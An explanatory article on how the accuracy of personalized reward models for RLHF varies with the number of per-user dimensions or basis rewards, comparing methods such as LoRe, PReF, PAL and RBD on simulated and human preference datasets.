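# How the accuracy of personalized reward models changes with the number of user dimensions or basis rewards

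## What is being varied when a reward model gets more dimensions per user?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that teaches a large language model to produce responses with higher reward. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a personalized reward model gives scores that depend on the user, so the same long, cautious answer can score high for one person and low for another.

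One person rarely supplies enough judgements to train a whole reward model. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025), a reward model trained on the answers of a single simulated user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Most personalized reward models therefore share nearly everything between users. They combine a common set of reward functions, called basis rewards, using a short list of weights for each user, called the user embedding.

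How long each user's list of numbers has to be is an empirical question. A longer list can express finer differences between people, but it requires estimating more numbers from the same few comparisons. Papers that report on "dimensions" or "rank" do not all vary the same thing, and adding one dimension or rank can give the model very different amounts of freedom from one paper to another.

### From choices to rewards

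The training data consist of comparisons: a prompt x, two responses to it, and a record of which response a given user preferred. To connect choices with rewards, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a user with reward function r, it gives

P(user prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

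When two responses have equal reward, each is chosen half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. Training finds the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

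With a single r for everyone, disagreement between people looks the same as noise. If half of a population always chooses the longer answer and the other half always chooses the shorter one, the best common reward puts no weight on length and gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, as it would if everyone chose at random. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this their main criticism of the standard model.

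The remedy is to give each user u a separate reward, built from shared parts:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · R(x, y) = w_u1 R₁(x, y) + … + w_uK R_K(x, y).

R₁ to R_K are the basis rewards, K is their number, and w_u is the user embedding. The idea comes from recommender systems, where a few underlying factors can often approximate a large table of users and items well. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) brought it to language models in this plain form, using B for the number of basis rewards. PReF, the version by Shenfeld and colleagues, uses J for the same number.

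In LoRe the basis rewards are linear in a frozen embedding. A pretrained reward model turns the prompt and the response into a vector e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers. Training fits a matrix V with 4,096 rows and K columns, so that R(x, y) = Vᵀe(x, y). User u's reward is e(x, y) · (V w_u), so each user has one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and all these directions lie in the K-dimensional subspace that the columns of V span. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use the same form in their method, RBD, and take their embeddings from the last token's hidden state in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

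When fitting the model, Bose and colleagues average the loss within each user before summing across users, so a person with five comparisons counts as much as a person with fifty. Eldagla and colleagues pool all comparisons, so users with more comparisons count for more.

### Basis rewards, latent vectors and adapters

K is the number of reward functions only when the reward is linear in the user's numbers. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), a 2024 method that Bose and colleagues ran as a baseline, instead uses two networks. An encoder network reads a user's past comparisons and outputs a latent vector, which was 512 numbers long in their runs. A second network computes the reward from this vector and the embedding.

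One latent number can then replace several basis rewards. Suppose the second network computes cos(z) times correctness plus sin(z) times length. Each user has a single number z, but varying z produces every mixture of liking and disliking the two qualities. A basis model needs two weights per user, both allowed to be negative, to cover the same mixtures. Conversely, a trained network may respond to only a handful of the 512 numbers it receives. The length of a latent vector is therefore only a loose guide to how varied the rewards can be.

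PAL falls between the two designs. Chen and colleagues' PAL-A variant gives each user an ideal point, which is a weighted average of K prototype points, and scores a response higher the closer it is to that point. A learned nonlinear map transforms both the response and the ideal point before the model measures the distance. With K = 2, the ideal points lie on a straight segment, but the map can bend that segment into a curve through many dimensions, so there may be no pair of linear basis rewards that reproduces the result. Their other variant, PAL-B, linearly mixes K prototype functions of the prompt, and Bose and colleagues point out that it is a special case of the factorized reward. In PAL-B, K is the actual number of basis rewards, although each one is a nonlinear function of the embedding.

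Adapter rank differs from the number of basis rewards, K. LoRA fine-tuning freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. The adapter rank is the inner dimension of that product. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 1 adds 8,192 trainable numbers and rank 8 adds 65,536, and the change affects every later layer. Bose and colleagues list LoRA as an option within their framework, with adapters in the early layers and K basis rewards at the output. All users share these adapters, so a higher adapter rank makes the common basis more flexible without changing the number of weights per user. If each user had a private adapter instead, even rank 1 would mean 8,192 personal numbers per adapted matrix, compared with a single weight per user at K = 1.

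The designs differ widely in parameter count. By the formulas in the LoRe paper, a model with five basis rewards and 643 training users has 23,695 trainable parameters, made up of five columns of 4,096 and five weights for each user. PAL with five prototypes and the same users has about 2.38 million, and VPL has about 2.36 million. Even within the linear family, models with the same K can differ in how many parameters they train. Shenfeld and colleagues train a neural network of half a billion parameters to produce the basis rewards, while LoRe fits only a linear layer.

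### Why K = 1 may mean no personalization at all

A model predicts a choice correctly when it gives the preferred response the higher reward, whatever the size of the gap, so multiplying w_u by any positive number leaves every prediction the same. The scale of w_u does affect the Bradley-Terry likelihood, where it represents how consistently a user chooses. For two responses one unit apart on a single basis reward, a weight of 2 gives an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one, and a weight of 0.5 gives 62%.

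With one basis reward (K = 1) and positive weights, a model ranks responses in the same order for every user. It can represent that one user is more decisive than another, but not that they disagree. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, cannot represent even the difference in decisiveness when K = 1, because it requires simplex weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, so every user's weight is 1.

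More generally, the K dimensions include whatever all users have in common. Eldagla and colleagues write w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is shared by all users and δ_u is specific to user u. The vector V w̄ is then the shared direction, which gives a typical user's reward, and V δ_u is the user's deviation from it. A deviation along the shared direction only scales the reward, which leaves the user's ranking unchanged unless the deviation is large enough to reverse it. That leaves K − 1 dimensions for deviations that change the ranking in other ways, so a model with five dimensions has four axes of disagreement.

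Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both allow negative weights, which reduces the number of columns needed to represent users with opposite preferences. With a single column v, one user can have the reward v and another −v, so K = 1 is enough. A simplex model needs two columns, v and −v. With weights a and 1 − a, their sum is a·v − (1 − a)·v = (2a − 1)·v, which runs from −v to v as a goes from 0 to 1. Longer columns extend this range as far as necessary, though accuracy does not depend on their length. One column with signed weights and two opposite simplex columns therefore produce the same rankings, and their accuracies were nearly identical in an experiment with simulated users.

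The same reasoning works for any K. Signed weights for K columns are points in K-dimensional space, and a large enough simplex with K + 1 corners encloses any finite set of such points. Its corners can serve as the new columns. So K + 1 simplex columns can represent everything that K signed columns can, and at equal K the simplex model is at a disadvantage of at most one column in what it can express. Training may still find good solutions more easily in one form than in the other.

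### Two users who disagree about length

Two hypothetical users, Ada and Ben, judge responses only by correctness and length. Ada's reward is correctness plus length, and Ben's is correctness minus length. Each always chooses the response with the higher reward. The table shows their choices in four comparisons between a response A and a response B, and three models' predictions of those choices.

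| Comparison | A more correct by | A longer by | True choices (Ada / Ben) | K = 1, positive weights | K = 1, signed weight on length | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | A / A | A / A | A / B | A / A |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | A / A | A / A | B / A | A / A |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | A / B | A / A | A / B | A / B |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | B / A | A / A | B / A | B / A |
| Correct, out of 8 | | | | 6 | 6 | 8 |

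Fitting one common reward to these eight choices by maximum likelihood gives correctness a weight of about 1.01 and length a weight of exactly 0, because Ada's and Ben's preferences about length cancel out. The model predicts with 73% confidence that each user will choose A in comparison 3, which is wrong for Ben. It scores 75% overall.

With K = 1, accuracy here is still 75% even if weights can be negative. If length is the only column, a weight of +1 for Ada and −1 for Ben gets comparisons 3 and 4 right for both users. But the model then predicts opposite choices for them on every comparison, so it gets one user wrong on each of the first two. No other single column does better, because the model gets one user wrong wherever they disagree if their weights have the same sign, and wherever they agree if the signs are opposite.

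Two columns are enough to get all eight predictions right. The first can be correctness and the second length, with weights (1, 1) for Ada and (1, −1) for Ben. The shared part w̄ is then (1, 0), which is correctness alone, and the deviations are (0, 1) for Ada and (0, −1) for Ben. A third column couldn't add anything, because the two users' rewards already lie in a plane.

The choice of columns matters more with simplex weights, which cannot be negative. If the columns are correctness and length, Ben cannot penalize length, and his best available reward is correctness alone, which predicts three of his four choices. To predict all four, the simplex model has to learn the columns "correctness plus length" and "correctness minus length". Ada's weights are then (1, 0), Ben's are (0, 1), and the model again predicts all eight choices.

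### Why a single column has no fixed meaning

The two solutions for K = 2 are the same model in different coordinates. For any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves every user's reward unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V w_u. In the example, R has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). It turns the columns for correctness and length into their sum and difference, and R⁻¹ turns (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, −1) into (0, 1).

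Eldagla and colleagues prove this invariance for their whole training objective, including its penalty terms, which depend on V and the weights only through V w̄ and V δ_u. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the same ambiguity caused problems in practice. Either the basis rewards or the user weights tended to grow very large, which hurt later performance, so they added a penalty on the squared size of the user weights. This penalty stops the drift in scale, but it doesn't rule out rotations of the basis, which leave its value unchanged.

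When weights are signed, an individual column has no fixed meaning, because a suitable R can give it any cosine similarity with a concept such as helpfulness without changing any predictions. The data do determine the subspace that the columns span, the shared direction V w̄, and each user's own direction V w_u. Researchers who want named axes have to derive them from these. Eldagla and colleagues propose taking the principal axes of the deviations, then rotating them to make them easier to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues took the principal components of their basis rewards over a set of responses and had GPT-4 name the extremes, which gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

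Simplex weights reduce the ambiguity but don't always remove it. If Ada's weights were (0.7, 0.3) and Ben's were (0.3, 0.7), the two basis rewards could be replaced with Ada's and Ben's own rewards. Changing the weights to (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then give the same predictions from a different basis.

Counting columns does not show how many dimensions a fitted model uses, because individual columns mean so little. K is the nominal rank, the number of dimensions the experimenter allows. Effective rank measures how many dimensions have noticeable weight. It is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of users' directions divided by the sum of all its singular values. Ada's and Ben's directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have two equal singular values and an effective rank of 2. If they cared about length only a tenth as much, with directions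 (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the first singular value would be ten times the second and the effective rank would be 1.36. Both would then choose A in all four comparisons, so a model with K = 1 would score 100% even though Ada and Ben still differ on length.

Eldagla and colleagues measured the effective rank of eleven named concepts, each a direction in embedding space, and got 3.48, which means the eleven labels amounted to three or four distinct directions. The directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, and five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of 1.54. Twenty columns in V can likewise amount to far fewer than twenty distinct directions.

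### Seen users, unseen users and what counts as a correct prediction

Held-out pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons outside the training data on which the model gives the higher reward to the response the user preferred. Random guessing scores 50%. Bose and colleagues compute it separately for each user, while Eldagla and colleagues define it over all held-out pairs, and the two figures can differ when some users have far more pairs than others.

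Seen accuracy is measured on new response pairs for users whose comparisons helped train the basis. Unseen accuracy is the accuracy for new users. To measure it, the researcher freezes the basis, fits only each new user's K weights from a handful of comparisons (few-shot adaptation), and tests on that user's remaining comparisons. For a new user with no comparisons, Chen and colleagues suggest starting with the average of the seen users' weights.

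A good shared direction raises both measures, so a high score on either does not by itself show personalization. Eldagla and colleagues therefore set every δ_u to zero after training and measure accuracy again. The difference between the two accuracies is the contribution of the per-user terms. In the example above, the full model at K = 2 scores 100% and the shared direction alone scores 75%, so the deviations contribute 25 points.

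Shenfeld and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve rather than accuracy. This is the chance that the model ranks a random comparison in which the user preferred the first response above a random one in which the user preferred the second. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures, but an area of 0.8 is not an accuracy of 80%, so the two can't be compared directly. Their win rates are even less comparable to accuracy because they measure how often a newly generated, personalized response beats a standard one. A language model picks the winner in the experiments with simulated users, and 28 human volunteers did so in a separate study.

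### The datasets and the origin of their labels

PRISM is the most used collection of individual human preferences in this literature. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics they chose themselves. In the opening turn, participants saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. In later turns, they rated two responses from the model whose opening response they had rated highest. The comparisons used to train a reward model are derived from these ratings, so a pair rated 80 and 79 counts the same as a pair rated 95 and 10 unless the researcher filters it out. Kirk and colleagues also found that responses in later turns were more alike and their scores closer together.

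Every PRISM participant wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same pair of responses. PReF starts from a table with users as rows and response pairs as columns, and it needs several users to judge each pair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore kept the participants' profiles and a selection of 2,262 prompts, and discarded the human ratings. They had a language model rewrite a baseline response to suit a randomly drawn participant. For each resulting pair, they then had GPT-4o play 50 participants and choose a response on behalf of each. This produced about 110,000 labels, none from a human, so results on this version of PRISM are about simulated users.

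*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose one response out of four, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The paper also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people, which Eldagla and colleagues mistakenly give as the number of participants in Community Alignment.

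The candidate responses differ from PRISM's, and this affects how many dimensions a model can find, because no number of basis rewards can capture a disagreement that annotators never see in the response pairs. Zhang and colleagues prompted a single model to write several responses that represent different values, because independently sampled responses tend to express the same ones. In a test with PRISM's prompts and labels from a GPT-4o judge, fine-tuning on the original PRISM responses barely moved a model towards any of four broad value orientations, and its win rate against the unmodified model stayed close to chance. With deliberately varied responses to the same prompts, the win rate rose to around 70–90%.

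Reddit TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, each with the identity of the worker who chose between them. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 annotations, who have about 4,000 labelled pairs each. Chen and colleagues used a variant under the same name that assigns labels by summary length, with a majority of users preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. No person chose these labels, so findings from the variant belong with those from simulated users.

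In the other two datasets, both the users and their choices are simulated. *PersonalLLM* (2024) defines a user as a set of weights over ten existing reward models, and the weighted sum of the models' scores decides each choice. Bose and colleagues drew these weights from a Dirichlet distribution. At the most extreme setting, almost all of a user's weight falls on one model, while milder settings spread it over several. Attributes, which Shenfeld and colleagues built for PReF, has seven qualities such as length, formality and humour, each with two opposite traits. A user is a pair of traits from different qualities, which makes 84 combinations, and GPT-4o simulates each user's choices.

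| Dataset | Users | Comparisons per user | Who produced the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | median 19 | human participants, through ratings |
| PRISM as relabelled for PReF | 1,500 profiles | about 73 on average | GPT-4o playing the participants |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67 | human annotators |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 after filtering | about 4,000 on average | human workers |
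| PersonalLLM, as used for LoRe | 1,000 seen, 1,000 unseen | 45 seen, 9 unseen | weighted sums of ten reward models |
| Attributes | 84 | 100 | GPT-4o with two assigned traits |

The number of comparisons used in a study can differ greatly from the number in the table. Bose and colleagues kept PRISM participants with at least six conversations, split them into 643 seen and 643 unseen users, and trained on half of each person's data, which left an average of 3.84 examples per seen user. They used only 100 or 150 of the thousands of Reddit TL;DR pairs available for each seen worker. Eldagla and colleagues selected 200 Community Alignment users with at least 50 usable pairs in English, who had a median of 225 pairs each. That exceeds the dataset's overall median of 67 because they selected prolific annotators and because a choice of one response out of four can yield three pairs.

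## What happens when the users are simulated and their preferences are known?

With simulated users, the researcher chooses how many separate preferences the users have and generates choices from them. The researcher can then run a rank sweep (training repeated at several values of K to compare accuracy) to see whether accuracy stops rising when K reaches that number. It may stop rising earlier, because preferences that were defined separately can lead to nearly the same choices.

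| Simulated users | Preferences built in | Values of K compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, random points in a plane | three groups | 1, 2, 3 | rises at each step, from 72.2% to 91.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR relabelled by length | two opposite groups | 1, 2 | 60.0% at K = 1, 92.8% at K = 2 |
| RBD synthetic control | ten concept axes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 89.0% at K = 1, level by K = 4 |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | ten reward models | 1 and one value chosen by validation | 86.3% at K = 1, 94.3% at the chosen value |
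| PRISM prompts with GPT-4o labels | no set number | a range on both sides of 6 | small gains beyond 6 |

The last row uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and the others use held-out pairwise accuracy.

### Three groups in a plane

In the simplest of these simulations, Chen and colleagues used random points instead of text responses and gave each user an ideal point. A user prefers whichever of two responses is closer to that ideal point after a linear map. In one version, every user's ideal point is one of a few true prototypes. In another, the ideal points are spread over the area between the prototypes.

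With three true prototypes in a plane, 100 users and 100 comparisons per user, PAL-A scored 72.2% with one fitted prototype, 83.96% with two and 91.26% with three. The positions of the fitted prototypes explain the increases. The single prototype was near the centre of the three true ones, so it matched every user poorly but still favoured responses that were not far from any group. With two, one prototype was at a true group's position and the other was between the remaining two groups, so users in those groups shared a prototype that matched neither group exactly. With three, each fitted prototype was close to a true one.

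Because the map is linear here, PAL-A reduces to a basis model of the kind described earlier. If A is the map and a the user's ideal point, the squared distance to a response x is

‖Ax − Aa‖² = xᵀMx − 2xᵀMa + aᵀMa, with M = AᵀA.

The last term is the same for both responses, so it drops out of every comparison. The first term is the same for all users, so only the middle term makes their preferences differ. Since a is a weighted average of K prototypes, the middle term is a weighted sum of K linear functions of x. The weights sum to one, so users can disagree along K − 1 axes. Three prototypes therefore give two axes, which span a plane.

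So the sweep matched the number of groups partly because three groups that don't lie on a line happen to need two dimensions. Six groups in the same plane would need no more than three prototypes, since a large enough triangle encloses them all. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations in 16 dimensions with up to six groups, where six groups in general position need six prototypes. A model of this form therefore never needs a K larger than the number of user groups, and it may need a much smaller one.

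Once that requirement is met, adding another prototype can't represent any user better. It only adds one more weight per user to estimate from the same comparisons. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of comparisons per user, accuracy improved and the true number of prototypes was easier to identify from it. In the 2024 version of the paper, they also warn that learning several prototypes can do worse than learning one when there are too few samples per user.

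### Two groups that disagree about length

For the length-labelled variant of Reddit TL;DR, Chen and colleagues used the ten workers who gave the most feedback. One column for length would be enough to describe all ten if its weights could be negative, but PAL's weights can't be, so it needs two prototypes.

| Version of PAL | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-A, frozen language model | 49.99% | 52.91% |
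| PAL-B, frozen language model | 51.51% | 79.54% |
| PAL-A, language model also trained | 61.28% | 90.00% |
| PAL-B, language model also trained | 59.96% | 92.82% |

All four versions start from OPT-350M, a small language model. The users and their disagreement are the same in every row, but the second prototype adds 33 points in the last row and only 3 in the first. A second prototype helps only if the underlying features distinguish long summaries from short ones. Replacing the frozen OPT-350M with another small model, DistilBERT, raised PAL-A's accuracy at K = 2 from 52.91% to 72.99%. Accuracy can therefore stay flat between K = 1 and K = 2 because the features are weak, even when the users hold exactly opposite preferences.

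In the same comparison, P-DPO, a competing method that personalizes the language model itself, scored 91.12% with five clusters of users and 91.04% with a separate vector for each user. Using more than two groups did not visibly lower its score, probably because each worker supplied at least 1,000 comparisons.

### Sixty personas and one signed direction

Eldagla and colleagues designed their control so that personalization would be necessary. For each of several named concepts, such as diversity and formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote pairs of responses that differed only in that concept. The researchers took the difference between the average embeddings of the two sides as the concept's direction. The directions for twelve concepts had an effective rank of 5.19, and the researchers used the ten most independent ones as the axes.

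Each of the 60 personas likes a few of these concepts, dislikes a few others and ignores the rest. The researchers discarded any candidate persona whose reward direction was too close to another's. They then took 60 prompts from Community Alignment and had the model write 20 responses to each, one for the high end and one for the low end of every concept. All personas judged responses from this common pool. If each persona had received its own responses, a single shared direction could have scored well just by detecting which response the model had written for which persona.

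A persona's utility for a response is the weighted sum of the response's ten concept scores, each standardized over the pool. The persona always chooses the response with the higher utility, and the researchers dropped pairs where the two utilities were close. This gave 14,400 choices, or 240 per persona. None of the test prompts appear in the training data, so memorizing which response wins for a given prompt doesn't help.

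On one split of the data, the pretrained reward model scored 48.0% and the best single direction for the whole population scored 52.2%, both close to guessing, while the true directions scored 100%. At least two personas made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct response pairs. This is about as much conflict as the design allows, because many of the 11,400 possible pairs within the 60 prompts had only one judge. Even if any two personas agreed only half the time, roughly a third of the pairs would show a conflict.

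With K = 1, LoRe scored 50.9% and RBD scored 89.0%, because only RBD allows negative weights, which can reverse the column for some users. With a second column, LoRe scored 88.8%, and the remaining difference from RBD was smaller than the variation between random seeds. Accuracy levelled off by K = 4.

The 89.0% accuracy with one signed column is surprising, because the model sorts all 60 personas into two groups and gives everyone in a group the same ranking, which is the exact reverse of the other group's. Two opposite rankings should not be able to capture preferences that vary along ten independent axes. If the personas' directions were random in ten dimensions and the responses differed equally along all ten, two directions at an angle θ would disagree on a share θ/180° of response pairs. The expected accuracy of the best K signed columns would then follow from the average angle between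 a user's direction and the nearest one the columns can represent.

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal, independent axes (calculated) | 59% | 64% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| RBD on the synthetic control | 89% | | level by here | | |

By the same rule, 89% corresponds to an average angle of only 20° between a persona and the nearer end of the single column. In terms of choices, the control's effective rank is much closer to one than to ten.

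Several features of the design could compress it. The concepts overlap, since twelve of them have an effective rank of 5.19. A response written to be high on one concept will usually move on others too. If most of the ten scores rise and fall together across the pool, a persona's likes and dislikes add up to a net liking or disliking of one common factor, and the sign of that net preference determines the persona's camp. Dropping near-ties strengthens this effect, because pairs that differ mainly on a minor axis tend to have close utilities. The rule against similar personas could not prevent this, because it compared directions in embedding space, where two directions can be far apart and still rank the actual responses alike. Its cap on cosine similarity also excluded near-copies but allowed near-opposites.

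Eldagla and colleagues report the effective rank of the concepts but not of the 60 persona directions, so it is unclear which of these features matters most. Their other scores are consistent with two opposing camps of personas. A direction fitted to the user's own choices scored 91.1% on the same single split, about two points more than one signed column scored on average. A direction fitted to another, randomly chosen persona scored about 58%, near the 50% expected if half of the other personas were in the opposite camp.

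A model can also score high in this control without recovering each persona's preferences. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each persona's fitted direction was closer to its own true direction than to any other persona's. RBD outperformed LoRe on this test by 16 percentage points over 12 paired runs, but about half of its fitted directions were still closer to another persona's true direction. A few dimensions were enough to predict most choices, but they were too few, or too poorly estimated, to tell the personas apart.

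### Ten reward models as ten tastes

PersonalLLM simulates each user as a weighted mixture of ten reward models, so ten basis rewards are enough to represent any number of users. Because the weights sum to one, the users' preferences can differ along at most nine dimensions.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe at three levels of diversity. They used cross-validation to choose the number of basis rewards from a list of values from 2 to 50, but did not report the accuracy for each value. Their results still allow a comparison with K = 1, because one baseline is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that fits one linear reward for all users on the same embeddings.

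| Diversity of users | One common reward, seen / unseen | LoRe, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (α = 0.001) | 86.3% / 86.4% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
| Middle (α = 0.01) | 87.8% / 87.2% | 94.6% / 93.6% |
| Lowest (α = 0.1) | 93.2% / 93.1% | 96.0% / 96.1% |

In the most diverse setting, nearly every user follows just one of the ten reward models, yet one common reward still predicts 86% of their choices. The ten models evidently agree about most of the pairs, partly because of how the pairs were chosen. For each user, Bose and colleagues kept the highest-scored and lowest-scored of the eight responses to a prompt, and different reward models are more likely to agree on which of these is better than to agree on two middling responses. Pairs with closer scores would probably have left more room for personal weights to improve accuracy.

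The gain over the common reward shrinks from 8 points to 3 as the users become more alike. Bose and colleagues call the lowest setting "near uniform", but its users are far from a uniform mixture. If each of the ten weights has the same Dirichlet parameter α, the expected sum of a user's squared weights is (α + 1)/(10α + 1). At α = 0.1 this is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for a user who splits their weight equally between two models and 0.1 for a user who weights all ten equally. The experiment therefore doesn't include a population in which everyone wants nearly the same mixture, where the gain from K > 1 should approach zero.

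Extra dimensions did not help when the method failed to use them. In the most diverse setting, VPL, which uses 512 numbers per user, scored 86.4% on seen users, level with the common reward. Eldagla and colleagues later found a formatting error in LoRe's released preprocessing code. They describe the error for PRISM and don't report checking PersonalLLM, so these figures have not been refuted but are less certain than replicated results.

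### Two traits out of seven

In the remaining simulations, a language model makes the choices. Attributes, the dataset by Shenfeld and colleagues, covers seven qualities: length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. Each of its 84 users prefers either more or less of two of these qualities. GPT-4o wrote the responses with contrasting traits, then judged them in pairs, with instructions naming the user's two preferred traits. It saw each pair in both orders, and the label is the average of its two answers. All 84 users judged the same 100 pairs, so every user has a label for every pair.

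By design, this population has an effective rank of exactly seven. If each user is a list of seven numbers, with +1 or −1 for the two chosen qualities and 0 for the rest, every quality matters to 24 users, 12 on each side, and no quality is correlated with any other. A single signed column for formality would give the model no information about the 60 users who have no view on it. GPT-4o's choices may still make some qualities correlated, since a judge told to prefer formal answers will probably also pick serious and polite ones.

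Shenfeld and colleagues used eight basis rewards for this dataset and published no comparison of different numbers. Eight is one more than the number of qualities, so the extra reward could capture whatever all the simulated users like in an answer, although Shenfeld and colleagues don't give that as the reason. Some of GPT-4's labels for the principal components of this basis match qualities in the design, such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Shenfeld and colleagues claim to have recovered only some of the seven axes.

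This is weak evidence about rank. GPT-4 supplies a label for any two sets of responses, even if they differ only by chance, and the procedure doesn't compare the components with random directions. The components are also sorted by how much the responses vary along them, and responses can vary a lot along a component even when the users' weights on it are small.

The same data show that a value of K means little unless the method is also known. Shenfeld and colleagues gave PAL eight prototypes to match PReF's eight basis rewards. With 20 answers from a new user, PReF scored 85% and PAL 61%. They call the measure AUC in the text and a win rate in the table's caption, but the gap is 24 points either way.

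### The sweep on PRISM prompts and the elbow at six

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of basis rewards using PRISM prompts, with GPT-4o answering in place of the participants. They fitted each new user's weights from 40 comparisons and measured AUC. AUC kept rising as they added basis rewards, but the gains were small beyond six, and they used six in their other PRISM experiments. One of the six dimensions can represent what all users share, which leaves about five axes of disagreement.

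GPT-4o received a profile of each participant, with their age, religion, education, statement of values, instructions for a chatbot, and ratings of how much they care about eight qualities such as creativity and factuality. The simulation has no preset number of preferences to compare with six, and it is unknown how many independent preferences GPT-4o draws from a profile. Shenfeld and colleagues instead compared six with a second estimate, which they computed from the table of labels using singular value decomposition (SVD).

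SVD takes a table with users as rows and response pairs as columns and writes it as a sum of patterns. Each pattern consists of one number per user, one number per pair, and a singular value that gives the pattern's strength. The patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the sum of the first J is the closest J-dimensional approximation to the table.

In the earlier example, Ada's row over the four comparisons is (1, 1, 1, −1) and Ben's is (1, 1, −1, 1), where +1 means choosing response A and −1 means choosing response B. With 50 users like Ada and 50 like Ben, the table has 100 rows and four columns, and its singular values are 14.1, 14.1, 0 and 0. Two patterns are enough to describe the table, one for the comparisons on which everybody agrees and one for those that divide the two groups. A plot of the singular values therefore drops sharply after the second, and this drop is called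 the elbow. If the users sometimes chose at random, the two zeros would become small positive numbers, but the drop would still be visible.

For the PRISM labels, Shenfeld and colleagues plotted the 50 largest singular values and found the elbow at about the point where the gains in AUC became small. They suggest using the elbow to choose the number of basis rewards without training a model for each candidate. That would save a lot of computation, but the agreement is weaker support for six than it seems, because the two estimates are not independent. Both come from the same GPT-4o labels, and PReF's training starts from the SVD. The method takes the J strongest patterns, trains the network to reproduce them, and then adjusts the network and the user weights together to fit the choices. In a model with ten basis rewards, the last four therefore start from patterns beyond the elbow, which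 may be mostly noise. Results varied much more between random seeds without this starting point, so the SVD does affect the trained model.

The elbow also depends on how much of the table is filled. GPT-4o's labels for PRISM fill only about 3% of the cells. If the empty cells count as 0 and are scattered at random, a standard result on random matrices implies that a pattern of disagreement can be distinguished from noise only if it shifts a typical choice from 50% to at least about 56%. If every profile had judged every pair, a shift to about 51% would be enough, so more labels from the same simulated users could move the elbow to the right.

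A reader can also overestimate the number of dimensions. The model assumes that rewards have few dimensions, but the table contains choices, and turning rewards into choices creates extra patterns. Suppose users and responses are spread evenly around a circle and each user always chooses the response with the higher reward. The rewards then have exactly two dimensions, but the singular values of the choices come in pairs with relative sizes 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. The elbow after the second value gives the right number of dimensions, while counting every value above the noise gives too many.

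### From simulated users to people

A simulation can show whether a method finds differences between users when they exist. RBD scores 89% where a common direction scores 52%, and PAL scores 93% where a single prototype scores 60%, so both methods can personalize. Eldagla and colleagues also planted a signal in real PRISM embeddings, which is a closer test of how a method would handle human data.

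The position of the plateau doesn't transfer in the same way, because it depends on influences unrelated to how many ways people differ. It can't exceed the number of items on the designer's list, which is seven qualities in Attributes and ten reward models in PersonalLLM. The choice of response pairs, the features and overlap between the listed items then reduce it further, to four or fewer out of ten in the RBD control.

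Simulated users also choose more consistently than people. Those in PAL's simulations and in the RBD control never contradict their own reward, and those in the control never have to choose between answers with nearly equal rewards. Human annotators get tired, misread answers and change their minds. This noise makes weak dimensions harder to estimate, so accuracy on human labels could plateau at a lower K than in these simulations, even if people's preferences have more dimensions.

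A separate problem is that GPT-4o plays all 1,500 people, so every label comes from the same model. Shenfeld and colleagues defend the procedure by citing PERSONA, an earlier project that found a high correlation between such labels and human preferences. But a high correlation could come entirely from preferences that most people share. It is less clear whether GPT-4o reproduces the differences between two people with similar profiles, and the number of useful basis rewards depends on those differences.

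Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the basis they had learned from the simulated users in Attributes on 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT. They estimated each person's weights from 15 comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's standard answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). So some people do care about qualities like formality and length, as GPT-4o understands them. Some volunteers chose the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suspect that the basis contained no axis that mattered to the second group. A sweep on simulated labels could not have revealed such a gap in the basis, because every simulated user was built to care about two of the seven qualities.

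## Where does accuracy stop rising for real annotators?

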